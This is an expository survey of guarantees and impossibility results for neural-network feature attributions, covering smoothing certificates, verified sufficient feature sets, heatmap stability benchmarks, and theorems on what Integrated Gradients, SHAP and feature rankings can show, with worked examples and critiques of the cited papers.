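Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) had already found a way to guarantee hard stability in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, but it requires changing the model. They replace the classifier with its average output over many masked copies of the input, keeping each feature in a fraction λ of the copies.

In their image experiments, they used 64 patches and 64 masks, arranged so that with λ = 1/4 each patch survives in exactly 16 masks. Restoring a patch can affect the output only for those 16, and by at most 1 for each, so it moves the average by at most 16/64 = 1/4. In general, each added feature changes a class probability by at most λ. The leading class can therefore lose λ while the runner-up gains λ, and the prediction is safe up to the radius

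r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities of the averaged model for the selected features. With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.1 and λ = 1/4, the radius is 1.4, so no single added patch can change the prediction.

This certificate holds with certainty because the average covers all 64 masks. However, the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ). That allows at most one patch for λ = 1/2, two for 1/4 and four for 1/8. A larger radius requires heavier masking, which makes the averaged model less accurate. Xue and colleagues saw the largest drops in accuracy with a ResNet-50. The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, not the original, and each prediction takes 64 forward passes.

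The bound is also conservative. When Xue and colleagues used an attack to search for harmful changes, the radius they found often covered up to half of the input, although a failed search does not prove that no harmful change exists.

Jin and colleagues report that sampling certifies more than smoothing, especially on images, though with RoBERTa smoothing was competitive at small radii when λ was 1/8. Their comparison plots the share of inputs for which no addition can change the prediction (smoothing) on the same axis as the share of additions that preserve it (sampling). If 5 percent of the additions changed the prediction for every image, the sampled rate would be 0.95, while the rate for any valid hard certificate would have to be 0. Sampling gives larger numbers partly because its guarantee is weaker. Its stronger advantage is that it applies to the model people use.

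They also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, usually raised the stability rate, most clearly for the ResNets. A theorem in the paper is meant to explain this. It shows that when smoothing is applied, a lower bound on the stability rate has its distance from 1 multiplied by λ.

The printed proof leaves out interactions between added and selected patches. If the output is 1 when patches A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, adding B to A raises the output by 1, but the formula in the proof gives 0. Including the missing interactions repairs the bound, because smoothing shrinks them at least as much as the terms already in the formula. A harder problem is that the theorem holds the distance to the decision boundary fixed, and smoothing can shrink that distance too. For example, if a model adds up one contribution per patch and predicts from the sign of the total, smoothing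 multiplies every total by λ, so no prediction changes and the stability rate stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't show that smoothing must improve stability, and the measured improvement is better evidence that it helps.

### Proving that a set of features is sufficient

Formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a region without sampling or replacing the model. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same however the other features vary within a stated range. Unlike in patch restoration, the remaining pixels are never missing and only shift by up to ε, so there is no replacement value to choose. The proof does not cover larger shifts.

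Their small example has three inputs with values (0, 1, 1), for which the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. To test whether the second and third features are sufficient, one fixes both at 1 and lets the first range from 0 to 1. A hidden unit that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ then lies between 3 and 5. Propagating these intervals through the whole network bounds the class 1 score between 15 and 22 and the class 2 score between 46 and 55. Class 2 scores higher for every value of the first feature, so the other two are sufficient.

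Intervals can also be too wide to prove anything. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. A verifier can get tighter ranges by splitting on whether each ReLU is active or inactive, but each split can double the number of cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

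A useful explanation must also be small, because the set of all features is always sufficient. The usual algorithm starts with all of them and tries to drop one at a time, keeping a feature only if the verifier can't prove that the rest suffice. This takes one query per feature, and the result depends on the order. Suppose that fixing A alone is sufficient, and so is fixing B and C together. If the algorithm tries A first, it drops A and ends with B and C, even though A alone is smaller. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, which researchers believe is harder than NP-complete problems. For models that add up a separate function of each feature, a number of queries proportional to the number of features is enough to find the smallest set.

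Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, whose output ranges enclose those of the original. A set that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. If the proof fails, the smaller network may be too coarse, so the method restores neurons in stages and tries again. They also report that sets chosen by heuristic methods were usually not sufficient.

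*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) shows how quickly the computation grows. The table gives average results for the paper's algorithm, FaVeX, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| ReLUs in the network | Allowed change ε | Pixels in the explanation | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 |
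| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 248 | 2,690 |
| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 452 | 14,318 |

For the smallest network, FaVeX was almost nine times as fast as trying the pixels one by one, which took 183 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the largest network took just over seven hours per image, so the average covers only three images.

The explanation in the last row contains 452 pixels, more than half of the image. The verifier proved that changes within ε to the other 332 pixels, even all together, cannot change the prediction, but it did not prove that the 452 matter. Each of them is in the explanation only because its query reached the 60-second limit without finding a counterexample.

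De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a version that separates pixels with a known counterexample from undecided ones. It lets the undecided pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same digits and network, it found counterexamples for 207 pixels, left 249 undecided and took 4,447 seconds.

### EVA: scores from verified bounds

*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of bound to produce a heatmap. Its method, EVA, uses a verifier to compute an upper bound on how far any rival class's score could exceed the predicted class's score if every pixel may change by up to ε. EVA then recomputes the bound with one region held fixed and scores the region by how much the bound falls. For an image classified as a dog, if the bound falls from 3 to 1 when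 the dog's head is held fixed, the head scores 2.

If the second bound is zero or negative, no allowed change to the rest of the image can make a rival overtake the predicted class, so the fixed region is a verified sufficient set. The score has no such guarantee because it is the difference between two upper bounds. If the true leads in the example were 2 and 1, the head should score 1.

The bounds can be very loose. On handwritten digits, simple interval propagation gave an average bound of 4.58, and a combination of three techniques gave 1.55. The true value is the same in both cases, so the first bound exceeded it by at least 3.03 on average. The tighter bounds also improved the deletion score from 0.148 to 0.089.

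| Images | EVA | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 500 handwritten digits | 1.29 seconds | 1.77 seconds |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 12.7 seconds | 7.19 seconds |
| 100 ImageNet images | 6,454 seconds | 8.39 seconds |

On small networks, EVA is about as fast as Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet, it took more than a minute per image, even though Fel and colleagues used a hybrid version that estimates the ranges in an intermediate layer by random sampling. Because samples can miss the extremes, the hybrid does not keep EVA's guarantee.

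### How far a heatmap can move

Other guarantees limit how much the scores themselves change when the input changes slightly. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the size of a change in the input. Let feature i's score be f(x) minus the output when that feature is covered with a fixed colour. An input change of size d changes each output by at most L·d, so the score changes by at most 2·L·d. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves guarantees for a wide family of methods that remove features, covering changes to the model as well as to the input.

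The plain gradient has no such bound in a ReLU network. For f(x) = ReLU(x), moving x from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the output by 0.001 but the gradient from 0 to 1. Even where a bound exists, it may be of little use because L is often intractable to compute for a deep network. If the best available estimate is L = 50, a change of size 0.01 could move a score by 1. An attacker can also manipulate heatmaps by changing the image or the model.

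In practice, researchers mostly measure stability instead of proving it. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compares heatmaps before and after five ordinary changes to an image: rotation, a sideways shift, higher brightness, noise and JPEG compression. The benchmark, FASS, covers four methods, four networks and about 70,000 images. It keeps a pair of images only if the network predicts the same class for both, since a faithful heatmap should change when the prediction does. Without this filter, up to 99 percent of the comparisons would have been between explanations of different predictions.

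The 99 percent figure partly reflects an unusual setup. The networks had learned the ImageNet classes, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not fine-tune them for the other two datasets, so many of those predictions were probably close to arbitrary. For ImageNet, they report that 63.3 percent of the pairs kept their prediction. This doesn't match their results by type of change, where even the highest rates for the five changes average only 40.8 percent. The filter is sensible whatever the right number is, but 99 percent is not an estimate of how often earlier studies went wrong.

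The FASS score averages three similarity measures: SSIM, a rank correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring positions. Grad-CAM scored highest on ImageNet, at 0.722, followed by Integrated Gradients at 0.457 and LIME at 0.332. The results table lists a rank correlation of 0.603 for Integrated Gradients, but the reported averages match the component scores only if that column has been rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation, in which case the actual correlation would be about 0.21.

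FASS also compares heatmaps position by position without undoing the rotation or the shift. If an object moves 20 pixels to the right, its heatmap should move with it, but that movement lowers the score. Grad-CAM's score falls less because its heatmaps on convolutional networks are enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid, with each cell 32 pixels wide. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar state that a method can be perfectly stable and still highlight irrelevant features.

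### What the certificate covers

The sampling certificate uses the attribution scores only to choose the set. Suppose one method gives four patches the scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3, 0.5, 0 and 0.2. The top two patches are the same, so both explanations get the same stability rate, although they disagree about which patch matters most. A completeness check could not distinguish them either, because it tests only the sum of the scores, which is 1 for both.

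A high stability rate also doesn't show that the network needed every selected patch. Selecting the whole image gives a rate of 1 at every radius, because there are no patches left to add. Jin and colleagues certify how the model behaves when it is given a particular set of patches and a random few of the others, with the rest set to zero. Like deletion and insertion scores, the certificate doesn't test the sizes of the individual attributions.

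## A theorem on what complete attributions cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, proves that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether less debt would have helped someone who was refused a loan. Debt can have a high attribution even when less debt would not have helped, and even if the lender computed the attribution exactly. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal PNAS in 2024.

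### Four models and their scores

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 3, and consider four small networks:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

C(x) = 1.5x − 1.5·ReLU(x − 2)

D(x) = −2x + 3·ReLU(x − 2)

Model B rises with slope 2 until x = 2 and then falls with slope −1. Its gradient is therefore 2 on the first two thirds of the path and −1 on the last third, so its average is 1. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives an Integrated Gradients score of 3.

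| Model | Output at the input | Integrated Gradients | Slope at the input | Output at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D | −3 | −3 | 1 | −2.5 |

A user who sees an output of 3 and a score of 3 can't tell whether increasing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The sign of the score doesn't show the direction either, since D has a negative score even though increasing the feature raises its output.

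These scores are all correct, since each equals the difference between the outputs at 0 and at 3, as completeness requires. With only one feature, every complete method must give the same score, so using more steps or a different path would not change it. Model C is an example of saturation, which Integrated Gradients handles by including slopes far from the input. As a result, the score does not determine the slope at the input.

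### The question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions but not the model, and has to choose between two statements about the model near the input x. In recourse, the user wants to find a change that would improve someone's outcome, so the statements could be that the output rises when feature i increases by up to δ, and that it does not. To detect a spurious feature, which the model should not rely on, the user asks whether the output changes at all when feature i changes by up to δ.

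Let h(a) be the probability that the user answers "rises" after seeing the list of attributions a. The quality of this rule has two parts:

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(a) over all models whose output rises

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(a) over all models whose output does not rise

In medicine, sensitivity and specificity are usually averages over patients. Here they are worst cases over models. A user who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the attributions can do better:

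sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Some rules do worse, such as answering "rises" whenever the score is positive. This rule fails on model D, so its sensitivity is 0, and on model B, so its specificity is also 0.

The theorem requires two properties of the attribution method. The first is completeness, in a form that allows many baselines:

Σᵢ aᵢ(f) = f(x) − E[f(X′)]

Here X′ is drawn from a distribution of baselines, and a single baseline is a special case. The second property is linearity, which means that adding two models adds their attributions, and multiplying a model by a number multiplies its attributions by the same number:

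a(αf + βg) = α·a(f) + β·a(g)

Integrated Gradients satisfies this because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The class must let a model behave in a given way near the input and still take a different value at the baseline. The baseline, or at least part of the baseline distribution, must therefore lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about.

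### How the proof works

For any score s and any behaviour near the input x, such as a slope of −1, we can build a model that has both. We give the model the chosen behaviour near x, set its output at the baseline to f(x) − s, and join the two parts with a straight line. By completeness, the score must then be s. Models B, C and D all have this form, with one bend each.

The same construction works for many features if the model adds up a separate function of each one, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Linearity lets us attribute each function separately. Integrated Gradients and SHAP also give a score of zero to features that a function ignores, so all of gᵢ's contribution goes to feature i:

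aᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)

We can now choose the local slope and the score of every feature independently, so any list of attributions is compatible with any combination of rising, falling and flat features, even if the user also knows the prediction f(x).

If a rising model and a falling model both receive the list a, the user answers "rises" with the same probability p for each. The user is then right with probability p on the rising model and 1 − p on the falling one. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

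*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) shows the same mechanism by plotting the attributions of two-dimensional functions at every point of the plane. With Integrated Gradients, a bump or ridge in the function affects the attributions of points far behind it, because the straight path from the baseline to those points crosses it. The paper calls these effects "shadows". Its own method, Reveal-IG, partly reduces them by using a different path. That may improve the attributions of ordinary functions, but in the one-feature example any complete method would still give models A, B and C a score of 3.

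Moving the baseline closer can help more. With a baseline of 2.9, the first three models get scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0, whose signs match the slopes. This is one argument for the nearby baselines of boundary-based attribution, at least for questions about equally small changes. With several features, however, moving to such a baseline changes them all at once, so a score may still not describe the effect of changing one alone.

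### Asking the model directly

The score from the baseline of 2.9 is the difference between two outputs, so one can get it without an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. For example, one can run the model with the feature at 3 and at 3.5 to see whether the increase raises the output. These two forward passes are enough to distinguish models A, B and C.

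They conclude that for a defined task, simply querying the model can outperform many complex attribution methods. Querying has an advantage here because the same outputs that the queries measure also define the correct answer. I don't think this makes the comparison unfair, since a user with such a task could run the queries too. But the result is little evidence about tasks that nobody can define as a change to the input, such as looking through heatmaps for something unexpected.

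The size of the change is part of the task definition. For model B, lowering the feature from 3 to 2 raises the output to 4, while lowering it to 1 reduces the output to 2. A loan applicant who can repay a certain amount of debt needs to know how repaying that amount would affect the output, and computing this takes one more forward pass after the original prediction.

Other questions take more passes:

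| Question | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Does one stated change raise the output? | 2 |
| Does the output vary by more than a tolerance when one feature moves within a range? | 11 in the example below |
| In what share of nearby inputs does the change raise the output? | 300 for an error of at most 0.1 with 90 percent confidence |
| What does one stated change to each of d features do? | d + 1 |

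For the second question, suppose the feature may vary between 2.5 and 3.5 and we know that the slope never exceeds 2 in size. Eleven evenly spaced queries put every point within 0.05 of a query, so the output at any point is within 0.1 of the nearest measured value. Without a limit on the slope, the model could have a narrow spike between two queries, and no finite number of queries could rule it out.

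In the third question, the other features can also vary. One can draw 150 random inputs near x and evaluate each with and without the change, using the sampling bound from the stability certificate. The answer is a share of inputs, so it can miss rare exceptions, as the certificate can.

Querying uses little computation when the user cares about only a few features. Querying every pixel of an image takes far more computation than Integrated Gradients, because each pixel needs its own forward pass. Querying also doesn't avoid the problem of unnatural inputs. Someone who changes an applicant's income but not the related debt-to-income ratio may be testing the model on an applicant who could not exist.

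### When an attribution does allow a conclusion

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models. It doesn't show whether, or how often, networks trained on real data behave like model B. A user who knew that the models in some application nearly always rise or fall steadily could reasonably draw conclusions from the signs of the scores, but completeness and linearity don't establish that.

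The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is linear but not complete. At x = 3 the gradient correctly gives 1, −1 and 0 for models A, B and C, because it answers precisely the question of how the output responds to an infinitesimal change. But it can be useless for larger changes. Consider

f(x) = x − 0.002·sin(1000·(x − 3))

This function never differs from x by more than 0.002, so raising x from 3 to 3.5 raises the output by about 0.5. Yet its slope at 3 is 1 − 2 = −1.

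Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study which extra assumptions make an explanation useful. In their version of November 2026, they start from a class of models that the user considers possible. The prediction at an input x rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They then draw n random inputs and consider the lists of outputs that the remaining models could produce on them. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the draw, it rules out at least one list that was possible given the prediction alone.

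This is a low bar, since ruling out a single list of outputs is enough. Several kinds of explanation still fail to reach it when the class of models is too rich:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
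| Some input with a different label | Decision trees of any depth, continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different label | | Decision trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The proof for gradients resembles the sine example. Given any finite sample of other inputs, one can bend the function in a tiny region around x to give it the desired gradient at x, without changing any output on the sample. For SHAP, the attributions at x depend on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A sufficiently deep tree can isolate all the sampled inputs in boxes where no input shares a feature value with x, so it can match any outputs there and keep the same SHAP scores. Günther and colleagues show that any finite number of explanations has the same weakness.

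The last two rows are also relevant to adversarial attacks. An attack finds an input with a different label, but the user can't infer anything certain about the inputs around it. If the search were guaranteed to find the nearest such input, the user would know that the label stays the same throughout the region closer to the original input, but practical searches give no such guarantee.

A limit on how fast the slope changes can make Integrated Gradients useful as well. In the one-feature example, a score of 3 over a distance of 3 means an average slope of 1. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of x, the slope at the input is at least 1 − 1.5β, so the output must be rising there when β is below 2/3. Model B violates any such limit because its slope drops by 3 at a single point, and abrupt changes like this can happen in any ReLU network. The user also needs to know β, which an attribution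 doesn't include.

Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data. They call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and accept that uninformative explanations can serve as heuristics for finding faults in code or exploring data. They object to using such explanations where people need to rely on the conclusion, and cite Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as supporting evidence.

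Another condition makes it possible to tell whether a model uses a feature at all. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines the common practice of averaging absolute SHAP values over a dataset and dropping the features with small averages. The paper constructs a function on a ring of data points for which the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point, although the output clearly depends on that feature. SHAP also evaluates the function on combinations of feature values that lie off the ring, and its values there cancel the feature's effect.

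Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled table can contain any combination of values from the individual columns. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for all these combinations, the model doesn't depend on the feature anywhere among them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a corresponding bound for averages that are small but not zero, and another for KernelSHAP, the most common way to approximate SHAP. These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns the scores at a single input. One could also test for dependence directly by replacing the feature's value in each shuffled row with a value from another row and comparing the model's two outputs.

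### A reply based on correlated features

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds to Bilodeau and colleagues by arguing that its own impossibility result is bleaker, because it applies to very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas theirs assumes complex functions with many linear pieces. This overstates the contrast, since model B has only two pieces. But the paper does identify a separate problem, which the product x₁·x₂ illustrates. At (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to 0. To predict all three changes by addition, each feature's score would have to be 1 and the two scores would have to sum to 1, which is impossible.

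The paper's remedy is to attribute the output to groups of features. In the example, a single score of 1 for the pair describes all three changes, because that score is lost if either feature is missing. Grouping solves the problem of joint effects, but not the problem in models A, B and C, where there is only one feature to group.

### When equally good models rank features differently

Correlated features also lead to an impossibility result that holds for any attribution method. Suppose two columns of a dataset, x₁ and x₂, are almost identical. The models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ then make almost the same predictions, and training might produce either one. The first relies more on x₁ and the second more on x₂, so a correct ranking of the features has to change with the model, even though the data and the accuracy stay the same.

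Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings by global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model training produces.
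- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a difference in output.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which holds if, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model in the class gives j the larger attribution and another gives k the larger attribution. A complete ranking must place one of the two features first, say j, and a stable ranking must then keep j first for every model. But a faithful ranking must place k first for the model that relies more on k, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

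Under the definitions as printed, the theorem does not need the third property, completeness. Faithfulness to the first model requires j above k, and faithfulness to the second requires k above j, so a stable ranking cannot be faithful to both, even if it leaves other pairs undecided. A tie between j and k would be faithful to neither. Completeness matters only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may not place j above k when the model gave k the larger attribution. This definition allows ties, so any two of the three properties can hold together.

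The premise alone doesn't require the two models to be equally good. Caraker and colleagues derive their equal quality from symmetry. If swapping features j and k leaves the data distribution unchanged, and the class contains the model with those two inputs swapped, then both versions have the same expected error and opposite attributions. Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable. If two features affect the outcome unequally, the better one may rank first every time, even when they are highly correlated.

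It is unclear how large the difference between the two effects has to be, because two of the paper's tables conflict. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, one table reports that the ranking flips between training runs 48 percent of the time, and the other reports 0 percent. Still, 68 percent of the 77 public datasets in the paper's survey had unstable attributions, which suggests that the problem is common.

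The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The project contains 305 theorems and 16 axioms, but the impossibility result uses none of the axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. The check confirms that the result follows from this property, but doesn't establish that the property holds for a given dataset. Writing the proofs in Lean also exposed two inconsistencies in the original axioms. The additional formulas are less certain. For gradient-boosted trees and two features with a correlation of 0.9, one formula predicts that the favoured feature gets 5.26 times the other's attribution, while the measured ratios of how often the trees used the two features were between 1.3 and 2.5. Caraker and colleagues describe such predictions as order-of-magnitude estimates.

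They write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because Integrated Gradients has both properties. The first theorem shows that models with the same list of attributions can behave differently near the input. The second shows that models trained on the same dataset can have different correct rankings. Querying a particular model can resolve the first ambiguity but not the second, because another training run could still produce a different model.

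To get a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues train several models and average each feature's attributions, a method they call DASH. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of flips from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. More models are needed when two features have similar attributions. If the average difference between their attributions is Δ and its standard deviation across models is σ, reducing flips to 5 percent takes about 2.71·σ²/Δ² models, which is 120 for Δ/σ = 0.15. Most of the computation therefore goes into training rather than forward and backward passes for attribution.

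The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from the model in use. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could give income and debt-to-income ratio as a joint reason for refusing an applicant when the two tie on average. But Lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group, might have produced a model that gives the ratio zero weight. The joint reason would then be stable across training runs but false for the model that refused the applicant.
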